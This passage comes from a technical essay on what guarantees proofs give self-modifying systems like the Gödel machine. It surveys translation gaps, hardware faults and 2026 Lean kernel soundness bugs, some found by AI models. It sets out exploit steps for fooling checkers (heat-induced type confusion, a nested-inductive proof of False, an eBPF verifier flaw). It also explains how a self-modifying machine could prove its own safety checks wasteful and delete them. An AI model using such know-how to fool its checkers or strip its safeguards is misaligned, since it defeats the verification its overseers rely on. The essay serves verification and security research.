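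The small defects that the seL4 project has found in unverified code involved hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and start-up code.

The assumption about start-up code is especially important for self-modification because a self-modifying program starts again with every rewrite, whereas an operating system may run for months between starts. The seL4 team proved an earlier version of its start-up code correct down to a detailed, executable specification, so proofs can extend to this step too.

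### Proofs about a translation of Rust

For seL4, people prove theorems about the C code that they then compile. Cryspen writes newer parts of its library libcrux in Rust, and its tool hax translates them into F*, a language designed for proofs. Cryspen's programmers prove theorems about the F* version, but users run the Rust version, so if hax translates a function wrongly, the theorems may not hold for the code that users run.

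Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, examined the 35 unverified transformations in hax, along with its libraries and annotations. The study presents five pieces of Rust code that hax translates without warning and that pass functional tests, but that have security gaps. According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, F* fully accepted three of them:

- **Overflow.** Suppose a program adds 200 and 100 as 8-bit numbers, which go up to 255. By default, Rust stops the program in a test build, but in a release build it continues with the answer 44. The F* model describes only the test build. A proof that a function either gives the right answer or stops may therefore be false of the release build, if another part of the program calls the function with numbers outside its stated limits.
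- **False assumptions.** Programmers can tell F* to assume a statement without proof. Kobeissi's example sets a certain bit to 1 and then assumes that it is 0. Because of this contradiction, F* accepts every later claim about the function.
- **Undefined rotations.** The cipher ChaCha20 shifts bits around in a circle by fixed distances. F*'s library for hax gave this operation a name but no definition. Kobeissi argues that code with the wrong distances would pass verification just as easily.

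The overflow example is the clearest case of a model that differs from the running program. The false assumption is a mistake (or a trick) by the programmer, and reviewers can search the source code for such assumptions. The argument about rotations holds for proofs that the code never crashes, but not for a proof that the code matches a specification written with the same operation, because F* could not show that rotating by 15 places gives the same result as rotating by 16.

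The other two examples contain loops. To prove that a loop ends, F* needs a number that gets smaller with each iteration. If the programmer supplies none, hax uses the constant 0, and F* then has to prove that 0 is less than 0. F* therefore cannot verify the loop, but this does not make it accept a false claim about the loop. Cryspen's January 2026 tutorial, *verifying a real world rust crate*, shows the same proof failing in Lean until the programmer supplies a suitable number. Both of Kobeissi's loop examples also failed full verification, though Symbolic Software attributes this to an unrelated limitation of F*. It adds that projects often accept such code without a full proof, in which case nobody should call it verified.

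Cryspen's later posts about hax do not answer the analysis directly. Bhargavan had already written in February that hax, F* and the Rust compiler all need careful review and testing. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026) lists a change merged in May whose title includes "concrete rotate_left", which suggests that the developers gave at least one rotation a definition. Cryspen's *Core-models* lists the translation as one of three trusted components, along with the models of Rust's standard library and of its basic operations. The developers now test the library models against the real library, with a few exceptions for code that the tests do not reach. They also translate test cases into Lean and check that the answers stay the same, but they do not yet do this for F*.

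Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) announces a new translation into Lean that uses a tool called Aeneas. Kobeissi had pointed to Aeneas's approach, which starts from a later stage of the Rust compiler, as the way to fix hax's more fundamental problems. The translation into F* still uses the old system.

### Shortening the path

A proof about the binary code itself removes the need to trust translation, compilation and linking. The Gödel machine's axioms require this kind of proof from the start. The seL4 team took a more practical route by first proving the C code correct and then proving that the binary matches it.

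A verified compiler requires one difficult proof, which then covers every program it compiles. This would suit a machine that rewrites itself often. Verification can also extend further than it does in CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé mention CakeML, which generates machine code directly, and CompCertELF, which adds a verified assembler for x86 processors.

Checking each translation is often easier than proving that the translator always works. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the company Framatome does this for nuclear safety systems. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, and a code generator turns it into C. A separate program then checks that every block and connection in the diagram has an exact counterpart in the C code, and that each block runs before the blocks that need its results. This checker shares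 no source code with the generator, so the two are unlikely to contain the same mistake. CompCert compiles the C code only after this check.

Berard and Kreckel also improved CompCert's code for copying memory, the component that had the bug on four processor families. An unverified program now proposes ways to merge neighbouring copies, and a verified checker accepts only correct proposals. Another verified step splits the result into copies small enough for single instructions, leaving much less unverified code. In a test with a real safety system, the functions that route input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet added the change to its product and still tests each complete system.

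Checking each translation separately suits self-modification, because the machine has to verify only one particular rewrite. The new code could come from an unverified compiler or an AI system, as long as the check accepts the binary. Just before the switch, the machine could also compare the bits in switchprog with the bits named in the proof. This would catch a copying error, but not a fault in the runtime library or in the step that transfers control.

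A Gödel machine may also rewrite its compiler, its runtime library and the checks themselves. The proof for such a rewrite has to take into account every later program that depends on them.

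## When the hardware makes errors

The right program in the right place still gives wrong results if the processor miscalculates or the memory loses a bit. The Gödel machine's hardware axioms assume that this never happens. Schmidhuber's sample axiom about the instruction pointer, the number that points to the next instruction, covers every cycle of the machine's life, so it is false if a stray particle changes one bit of that number in even one cycle. Verified software has the same weakness. The seL4 project warns that its proof's predictions do not apply after a cosmic ray has changed the memory.

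### Faults during checking, installation and use

Before a switch, check() tests only the form of the proof's last line, since no instruction can add an incorrect one. But the proof is kept in ordinary storage, where a fault can change a line after the machine has derived it. Suppose the searcher has just proved that a rewrite is harmful, so the last line has "<" where a target theorem has ">". In ASCII, a common code for text, "<" is 00111100 and ">" is 00111110. If the machine uses this code and the seventh bit flips, the line becomes a target theorem, and check() installs the harmful rewrite. Rechecking the whole proof would expose the error, because the changed line no longer follows from the earlier ones. This works only if the machine hasn't removed those lines with delete-theorem.

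The next opportunity for a fault is the installation. In the running example, switching yields 1,045 and continuing yields 1,000. Suppose that, with probability p, a fault during installation ruins the new code and the machine earns nothing from then on. The expected total after switching is then (1 − p) × 1,045, which is more than 1,000 only if p is below 45 / 1,045, or about 4.3%. The limit depends on how long the machine has left to benefit from the rewrite:

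| Cycles left | Continuing | Switching without a fault | Switch pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 605 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,945 | 8.6% |

A modern computer can easily stay within these limits. But if switching yields only 1,000.001, a one-in-a-million chance of a fault is enough to cancel the benefit.

Faults can also occur later, while the new code is running. Even if they are equally likely under the old code, they can change which option is better, because they shorten the machine's expected life and leave less time to make up for the reward lost during installation. Suppose each cycle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that ends all reward. With 1,000 cycles left, switching yields an average total reward of about 641, and continuing with the old code yields about 632. If the chance is 1 in 500, switching yields about 422 and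 continuing about 432.

### A wrong reading becomes a theorem

The state2theorem instruction adds a line to the proof stating what part of the machine's storage contained at a particular cycle, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. The machine doesn't have to derive that line from its axioms. Schmidhuber argues that the computation has already shown it to be true, and that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it will output.

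Schmidhuber saw that such readings could lead to contradictions. The instruction pointer, for instance, changes many times while the machine is reading it. So state2theorem first checks whether the bits might change during the reading, and does nothing if they might. This check covers changes made by the machine's own instructions, but not those caused by a faulty memory cell.

Suppose the initial-state axioms give bits 7 to 9 as 010, and no instruction ever writes to them. The hardware axioms then imply that they are still 010. If a cosmic ray flips bit 9, state2theorem adds a line giving the bits as 011. The same proof can now show that bit 9 is 0 and that it is 1, and a few more steps lead from this contradiction to a target theorem for any rewrite. Here the reading is correct and the hardware axiom is false. If the bit is unchanged but the machine misreads it, the reading is false, but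 the result is the same.

A misreading does limited damage because the machine clears the proof before it tries the next proof-building program. But a bit that has actually flipped stays flipped, so later attempts can reach the same contradiction. The searcher spends most of its time on short programs, and once the contradiction is easy to reach, a short program can use it to "prove" that almost any string of bits is a good replacement for the machine's software. How soon this happens depends on how hard it is to prove that the flipped bit should not have changed.

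### Theorems that hold with a stated probability

Schmidhuber briefly describes a version for unreliable hardware, which he thinks may be the most realistic one. The rules for expected values, which already cover the environment, would then cover the hardware too. Proof checking would have to change, because no theorem would be certain and a line of a proof could at best be true with a stated probability. A wrong reading, like a surprising input, would then not necessarily contradict the axioms.

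He gives no sample axiom for this version, but one could state that the chance of a fault in each cycle is at most 10⁻¹⁵. The chance that a billion-cycle calculation goes wrong is then at most 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million, even if the faults are related. However, a processor running three billion cycles per second could have an average of one fault about every four days without violating the axiom. A machine meant to run for years needs a much smaller bound, and its designers need evidence that the hardware meets it.

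Anyone relying on repeated checks needs to know how faults are related. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the checker accept a certain invalid proof. If faults are independent, the chance that it accepts the proof twice is one in a million. If the 1 in 1,000 is instead the chance that the chip has a defect that always causes this mistake, a second check on the same chip leaves the chance at 1 in 1,000.

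The hardest requirement is that the stated probability must hold for every program the machine might install, including programs not yet written. A single number for the whole machine is a reasonable fault model if errors come from random cosmic ray strikes, but a poor one if the chance or effect of an error depends on the program.

### Breaking a type system with heat

Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, showed how much a program can influence the effect of an error. A Java virtual machine runs programs from sources the user may not trust, so it first checks each program's types, which label the kind of data each piece of memory holds. Researchers had proved the type system sound, partly with machine-checked proofs, so a program that passes the check should never reach memory belonging to the trusted parts of the system. As in a Gödel machine,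 the protection comes from a check before the code runs.

Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passes the check and then waits for a memory error:

1. It fills most of the available memory with objects of type B, plus a single object of type A. Almost every word in memory is now a pointer (an address) to the A object.
2. It reads these pointers over and over until one of them has changed.
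3. A flipped bit makes that pointer lead somewhere else, most likely to another area full of pointers to the A object.
4. The program follows the damaged pointer to a place where, according to the type rules, there should be a pointer to a B object. It finds a pointer to the A object instead.
5. The program now has access to the same object under two types. It can store a number under one type and use it as an address under the other, which lets it write to any location it likes.

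They calculated that about 70% of single-bit errors in the program's data space would let it take over IBM's virtual machine. When they flipped random bits anywhere in a computer's physical memory, the program took control in 998 of 3,032 trials, or 33%. This rate was lower because many of the flips were in memory the program did not occupy. For comparison, they cite an earlier study in which a memory error in the code of ssh, an ordinary program for secure remote login, had about a 0.1% chance of compromising it.

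For real errors, they opened a PC and placed a 50-watt spotlight about two centimetres from the memory chips. At 80 to 100 °C, isolated bits began to flip. A successful attack took about a minute of heating, and in about 15 trials against IBM's virtual machine, the success rate was roughly the 71% they had predicted. (This is higher than 33% because an error that did nothing just meant waiting for the next one. The other attempts ended in a crash.)

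The soundness theorem remained valid. As Govindavajhala and Appel point out, all such proofs assume that the computer faithfully executes its instructions, and the lamp made that assumption false. They add that the technique also works against proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

The program in this attack exploited errors that the lamp had caused, but a program can also cause errors itself. In Rowhammer, an effect that Yoongu Kim and colleagues described in 2014, a program that repeatedly accesses the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it never accesses. On such a chip, the probability of a fault depends on which program is running, so measurements made with the old code cannot establish it for the new code.

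Error-correcting memory is a good defence against isolated flips. It stores 8 extra bits with every 64, enough to correct any single error and detect any double one. Govindavajhala and Appel estimated that it would add about 3% to the price of a PC. But Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, note that it cannot detect errors that arise during a computation or on unprotected connections, and that it is ineffective against three or more flips in memory. Errors inside a chip also often affect more than one bit. When *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a graphics processor (GPU), single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

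### Processors that silently miscalculate

Until recently, most research on hardware errors concerned radiation. Companies with very large numbers of computers have since found that defective processors are a bigger problem. At Facebook (now Meta), files went missing from a database after decompression. The software calculated each file's size first and skipped empty files, and for some files with contents it was getting a size of zero. Engineers eventually traced this to a single processor core, as Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) report in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. When they used it to calculate powers of 1.1 and drop the decimals, they got these results:

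| Calculation | Result on the faulty core | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 0 | 156 |
| 1.1⁶⁸ | 0 | 652 |
| 1.1⁷⁸ | 1,692 | 1,692 |

The computer's logs showed nothing unusual. Tests on hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of processors with silent errors. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few cores with such errors per several thousand machines at Google, which it terms "mercurial" cores.

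For self-modification, the most important observation in *Cores that don't count* is that a defect may affect only one component of a processor, so a small change to the code can greatly change how reliably the code runs. Suppose the old code never calculates powers and the new code does so constantly. On Facebook's faulty core, the old code could have run for years without an error, while the new code might fail almost immediately. As with the registers missing from CompCert's specification, the old code's good record would be poor evidence that the new code would run reliably.

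The rates have not fallen since. Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit flip, and attributes the increase to denser chips. Google's engineers offer part of the explanation in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), which reports that at least ten times as many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests as the industry aims for. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine with a life of 100 years that spends 10 of them building itself faster hardware. Existing chips are already hard to test, and the machine's proof would have to rely on axioms about chips that don't exist yet.

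Still, one in a thousand is a small risk for a single computer. Even if such a defect always reduced the new code's earnings to zero, the expected total from switching in the running example would be 0.999 × 1,045, or about 1,044. A designer who wants to improve the odds would usually gain more by checking the world model.

### Errors in AI training clusters

The risk is different for a system that runs on thousands of processors, as the largest AI models do. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from two companies. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs to silent corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google, while training that later model, repeated about 0.25% of steps because it suspected corruption.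 The hardware was at fault in 6% of these cases, or about one in every 6,700 training steps.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 computers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same models on them as on healthy ones. In one experiment, three of the 15 made no errors. The worst got about 3% of the values in one type of calculation wrong. Models trained from scratch on the faulty computers reached a similar score on the training data, but their parameters drifted from the correct ones. In some later fine-tuning runs, the errors ruined the model.

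Training can tolerate many errors because its numbers only need to be roughly right. Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits in the inputs of a small language model's calculations. Flips in the exponent, which sets a number's order of magnitude, measurably affected the model's performance, but flips in the sign or the remaining digits did not. Proofs and program code tolerate fewer errors, because a single flipped bit can change "<" to ">" in ASCII text and reverse an inequality.

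The most detailed evidence on what triggers these errors comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Whether a GPU made an error depended on the operation, the number format and the size of the input values. When the researchers repeated the work that had first raised suspicion, failure rates ranged from every run to one in 100 million. Error-correcting memory, temperature sensors and other standard monitors showed nothing unusual. Adding code to record intermediate results made errors rarer on two of the GPUs, so trying to measure a fault can change how often it causes errors.

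Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared about a year later, which ByteDance's engineers attribute to wear. A hardware axiom stated "for all t" can therefore be true when the designers test the machine and false a year later, and so can an axiom that assumes a fixed probability of error. General stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. ByteDance has dealt with 40 incidents by running the same training steps on separate groups of GPUs and comparing the results bit by bit.

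### Proofs that allow for faults

A proof can include faults in its model of the machine instead of assuming perfect hardware. Elsman (2007) describes a result of this kind by David Walker and colleagues, who translate programs in a simple language into versions that perform every basic operation three times. The translated program takes a majority vote before each function call or choice between two branches. A type system checks that the program does this correctly, and a theorem guarantees that any program that passes will run correctly even if a transient fault occurs. Other type systems, for assembly code, check that programs detect faults rather than correct them. One ensures that if a fault makes the program jump to the wrong block of code, the program detects the error before it leaves that block.

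The theorem about voting covers one transient fault. A second fault could corrupt another copy of the same value, and two wrong copies can outvote the right one. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This improvement over a single copy depends on the errors being independent. Dixit and colleagues ran their test three times in a row on the faulty core and got 0 for 1.1⁵³ each time, so a vote among those results would have been unanimous and wrong. The theorem would still be valid, because it covers a transient fault and the core's defect is permanent.

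Tripling every operation also slows down a machine that carries out one operation per cycle. The new code in the running example would earn about 0.37 per cycle instead of 1.1, and switching would yield about 348. It makes more sense to protect only the steps where an error would do the most damage. Suppose a check takes 5 extra cycles and repairs any fault in the installation. Switching then yields 945 × 1.1 = 1,039.5, so the check is worthwhile if the chance of a ruinous fault is above about 0.5%.

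Proof checking is especially easy to protect, because it is quick and always gives the same answer on working hardware. The machine could send each proof to three computers with different processors and switch only if all three accept it. An invalid proof would then get through only if all three made a mistake, while a fault that made one of them reject a valid proof would merely cost the machine a useful rewrite. (This doesn't help if they all run checker software with the same bug.)

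However, a self-modifying machine may remove such protection. If its axioms describe perfect hardware, they imply that a second calculation always agrees with the first, so the machine can prove that comparing the two wastes time. Suppose the old code uses one cycle in eleven for these comparisons. Deleting them raises its reward from 1 to 1.1 per cycle, which lets the machine prove its target theorem. To prevent this, the designers have to include hardware faults in the axioms. If the axioms give the unprotected code a 5% chance of losing all its reward, and the protected code no such risk, switching is worth only 0.95 × 1,045, or about 993, so the machine keeps its checks.

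## When the proof checker accepts a false proof

If three computers run a checker with the same bug, all three accept the same invalid proof, however good their hardware is. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had found very few such bugs in Lean's kernel. Then AI models became good at finding them, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's developers had to close several routes to a proof of False.

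### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of the statement as a value of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. Let A be "the new search routine takes half as many steps as the old one", and let B be "switching to it raises utility". The proof by modus ponens then becomes a single expression, f(a), which the kernel checks as follows:

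1. It looks up a and finds that its type is A.
2. It looks up f and finds that its type is "if A then B".
3. It compares the input that f requires with the type of a. They match, so f(a) has type B.

If `a` were a proof of some other statement, step 3 would fail and the kernel would reject the expression. A proof with millions of lines is a far bigger expression, but the kernel checks it with the same kinds of comparison.

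Because the kernel rejects invalid steps, we have to trust only the kernel, not the method used to find the proof. If a search program proposes 999 bad proofs for every good one, the bad ones only waste time.

A kernel can accept a proof of False because its programmers made a mistake, or because the logic itself is contradictory. In 1901, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the logic of his day. That logic allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. Every perfect checker for those rules would have accepted a proof of False, so comparing checkers would not have revealed the contradiction.

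There is strong evidence that Lean's logic has no such flaw. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that it is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus an extra axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, including statements about what a program will do. A correct kernel could therefore accept a proof of a false statement about a program only if the extended set theory, which mathematicians have studied for about a century, also proved that statement.

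If a bug in the kernel lets through a proof of False, a Gödel machine can prove the target theorem for any rewrite, even one that erases the checker. Requiring a larger margin doesn't help, because the machine can "prove" a gain of a million just as easily. This can happen even if every axiom is true and the hardware is perfect.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

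On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It had no steps marked as unproved, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had attacked lean-zip in April, reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False. The disproof did not depend on the Collatz procedure, and the same trick would also have "proved" the conjecture.

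*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. Programmers define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a family tree might consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. This type is nested because family trees occur inside a list. The kernel handles it by generating an auxiliary type, a version of "list" just for family trees, and checking that.

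The auxiliary type can leave something out. Imagine a kind of list whose type carries a label that none of the actual lists use. The label doesn't appear in the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked whether it made sense. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* preserves the exploit as a test, and it works like this:

1. The file declares a type E. Its definition applies another type, L, to E and to an extra argument b, which plays the part of the unused label.
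2. The kernel replaces this with an auxiliary type that doesn't contain b, and checks only the auxiliary type.
3. The unchecked b contains a malformed projection. A projection takes one component out of a structure, and this one treats a value of type W as if it had the unrelated type C.
4. With E in place, the file can build a proof of False.

Security researchers call this type confusion. Govindavajhala and Appel achieved something similar by heating memory chips until a pointer changed, but Kumar's file needed no hardware fault. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), the proof of False used no axioms, so listing its axioms would not have revealed the problem.

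Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what people write into expressions for the kernel, checks the argument and rejects it. Kumar's file used metaprogramming, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file, to bypass the front end and send the declaration straight to the kernel. De Moura calls suggestions to restrict metaprogramming misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory, and because the kernel must not depend on untrusted software to avoid building bad expressions. His argument applies even more strongly to a Gödel machine, where arbitrary programs build the proofs and there is no front end.

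nanoda did look at the argument that the official kernel skipped. However, the old version didn't check that the type named in a projection was the right one, so it accepted the malformed expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner's hypothesis is that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

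De Moura describes the two bugs as unrelated, but they may have had something in common. According to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, Lean's own kernel also failed to check that the structure named in a projection matched the value. Lean's developers later made the kernel compare those names as an extra precaution.

A fix was ready one hour after Gopinathan's report. The kernel now checks arguments that disappear from the auxiliary type. Breitner reviewed the change, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

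### More bugs, found with AI

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had set Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and some in alternative Lean checkers. These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the two proof assistants, because Claude had more expert hints for Rocq. Claude also missed the Collatz bug, which was already in Lean at the time, since VulnCheck lists every version before 4.32.2 as vulnerable.

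Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, Lean's developers fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, which already allows cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

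After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six more fixes. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) classify only one of the six as a soundness bug that affected users of comparator, and nanoda caught all the mistakes. Selsam then reported three more ways to prove False, which the release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) describe.

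One bug came from a shortcut in how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal. The kernel's test misses some equalities, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To avoid repeating work, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. It therefore treated A and C as equal only if it had already compared A with B and B with C. An OpenAI agent built a file that made the kernel produce both results while processing the definition of one type. As a result, the kernel generated a rule for reasoning about the type that required four inputs, and a matching rule for calculation that supplied only three. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows how this mismatch leads to a proof of False.

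The next bug concerned the difference between proofs and data. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must prevent anyone from taking data out of a proof. Otherwise one proof might contain "true" and another "false", and since the two proofs are equal, true would equal false. The kernel has a guard against this, which it applies only to statements. For certain expressions, the kernel's test could not determine whether they were statements. It returned "no" instead of rejecting them, so the kernel skipped the guard. The developers corrected the test, and then a copy of the old version in another file.

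The remaining route, like the buffer overflow that Gopinathan found in April, went through Lean's runtime library. The library counts how many places are using each object, and it stored this count in 32 bits. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could overflow the count, which corrupted the library's record of the object. The library could then free memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use this to prove False. In the same release, the developers started requiring a newer version of GMP, the library that does Lean's arithmetic with large numbers, because older versions sometimes give wrong answers. Even a kernel of only a few thousand lines relies on all of this other software.

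All three of Selsam's August bugs require a deliberately constructed file, so they are no threat to mathematicians who check their own work. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Lean's *Validating a Lean Proof* still distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. By this standard, every proof a Gödel machine finds also belongs in that category.

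### A valid theorem displayed as a false one

A checker can also work correctly while the screen shows the wrong theorem. Suppose a user defines a new symbol that stands for 4 and tells the system to print it as "5". The kernel accepts a valid proof that 2 + 2 equals this symbol, and the screen shows "2 + 2 = 5".

Freek Wiedijk introduced the term "Pollack-inconsistency" for failures of this sort, after Robert Pollack, who had asked what it takes to believe a machine-checked proof. A system passes Wiedijk's test if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. If a formula's meaning changes when the system reads it back, the printed text may also mislead a person. Wiedijk showed that many proof assistants failed this test and proposed a small change to their printing code that would fix the problem.

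Similar tricks still work on readers who look only at the theorem. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a writer called Sonny presents seven tiny Lean files that all build. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six tricks, and running the proof through the kernel again exposes a third. The other three pass every automatic check, including nanoda's, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice them.

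A misleading display can't cause a Gödel machine to rewrite itself, because check() tests the formula and not its printed form. The display could still mislead designers who review a list of proposed rewrites to decide whether the utility function is right. It is safer to keep the intended statement in a separate file and have a program compare it with what was proved, as Anthropic did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

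### A checker inside Linux

The Linux operating system has used a gate of this kind for years. Users can submit small programs, called eBPF programs, to run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could take over the whole computer, so a checker called the verifier examines each one first. It follows the paths the program might take, tracks the values each register could hold, and rejects the program if it might access memory it shouldn't.

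In 2017 Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, reported a mistake in how the verifier tracked values. An attacker could use it as follows:

1. The program puts a 32-bit number consisting entirely of 1s into a 64-bit register. The processor fills the other 32 bits with 0s, but the verifier assumed that they would be 1s.
2. The program tests whether all 64 bits are 1s.
3. The verifier concluded that they always are, so it didn't examine the instructions for the other case.
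4. On the real processor the test fails, and the unexamined instructions run.

A mistake in the eBPF verifier meant that an ordinary user could gain full control of the computer. It resembles the mistake in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, but there the assembler rejected the bad instructions, while no later step checked the programs that the eBPF verifier accepted.

The verifier also has a harder job than Lean's kernel. It isn't given a proof that the program is safe, so it has to establish safety itself, which takes far more code. A machine that required a proof with each rewrite could use a much simpler checker. Linux developers have corrected further errors in the verifier since 2017, and many versions of Linux now let only administrators load eBPF programs. These versions still use the verifier, but no longer rely on it to stop a hostile user.

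### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he explains that simpler systems such as HOL Light start from a little logic and a few basic principles. Their developers then construct inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, proving from those principles that each construction works. If they make a mistake, the kernel rejects the result as it would any other bad proof. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, so a mistake in its code for them can produce a contradiction. He adds that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from its kernel's treatment of recursive functions.

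The bugs of August 2026, which came to light after Paulson's post, mostly support his argument. The exploits for the equality test and for the guard on proofs both relied on inductive types. But the overflowing counter was in the runtime library, so a smaller kernel built on the same library would have had the same problem. Paulson also admits that the alternative is hard work, comparing it to breaking rocks, and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

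Another objection is that proofs need not be stored at all. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a programming language in which "theorem" is a protected data type that only the kernel's functions can create. Anything of that type must have been derived by the rules, so the system can discard the proof. The Gödel machine uses the same idea when it allows new proof lines only through certain instructions. Discarding proofs saves a great deal of memory, but nobody can recheck them afterward. For a machine that is about to replace its own software, the stored proof seems worth the memory. It lets the machine detect a flipped bit, and it lets the designers run old proofs through a corrected checker after finding a bug.

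Users can also enlarge the trusted part themselves. Lean normally evaluates expressions by its own slow and careful rules, but users can choose to compile them and trust the result. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, exploits a function that extracts a piece of a text. For a piece at an enormously high position, Lean's rules gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole original. This made it possible to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed in a few lines. The kernel had no bug here. Lean lists the use of compiled code as an extra axiom, so anyone who read the list of axioms would have seen that the proof depended on the compiler.

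### What a second checker adds

Suppose that each of two checkers accepts 1% of invalid proofs. The share that both accept is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first does)

If two checkers each accept 1% of invalid proofs and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of invalid proofs. If half of the invalid proofs that get past one checker also get past the other, both will accept 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, which is 50 times as many.

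The bugs of 2026 give some idea of how independent nanoda is from Lean's official kernel:

| Mistake in the official kernel or its runtime | What nanoda did with the false proof |
|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | The old version accepted it, because of a different bug |
| Selsam's first group of mistakes | Caught them all |
| Equality test that depended on order | Rejected it |
| Skipped guard on taking data out of proofs | Accepted it |
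| Overflowing counter | Was not affected |

This record is useful, but it falls well short of showing that the checkers fail independently. In the fourth case, two separately written programs accepted the same false proof (Lean 4.33.1 release notes, 2026). People who write checkers for the same logic face the same difficulties and can make the same mistakes. Copying makes this more likely. The checker lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its author had copied the official kernel's handling of inductive types.

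The 1% figure describes an arbitrary invalid proof, so it is no guide when someone designs a proof to fool both checkers. Kumar's proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part the official kernel never read. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) warn that a bug leaving part of a proof unread is especially dangerous, because that part can contain whatever is needed to fool another checker. The unread part of Kumar's proof could also have contained material aimed at a third checker.

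De Moura argues that the Collatz case nevertheless shows that independent checking works. The false proof needed two distinct bugs, and it would have failed against the current version of nanoda. He is right about that case, so keeping every checker up to date is good advice. But the guard bug weakened his argument within three weeks, because even a user with the latest versions of both programs had no protection against it until Selsam reported it and the developers fixed it. Running lean4lean as well would probably have helped, since Lean's developers believe it never had this bug.

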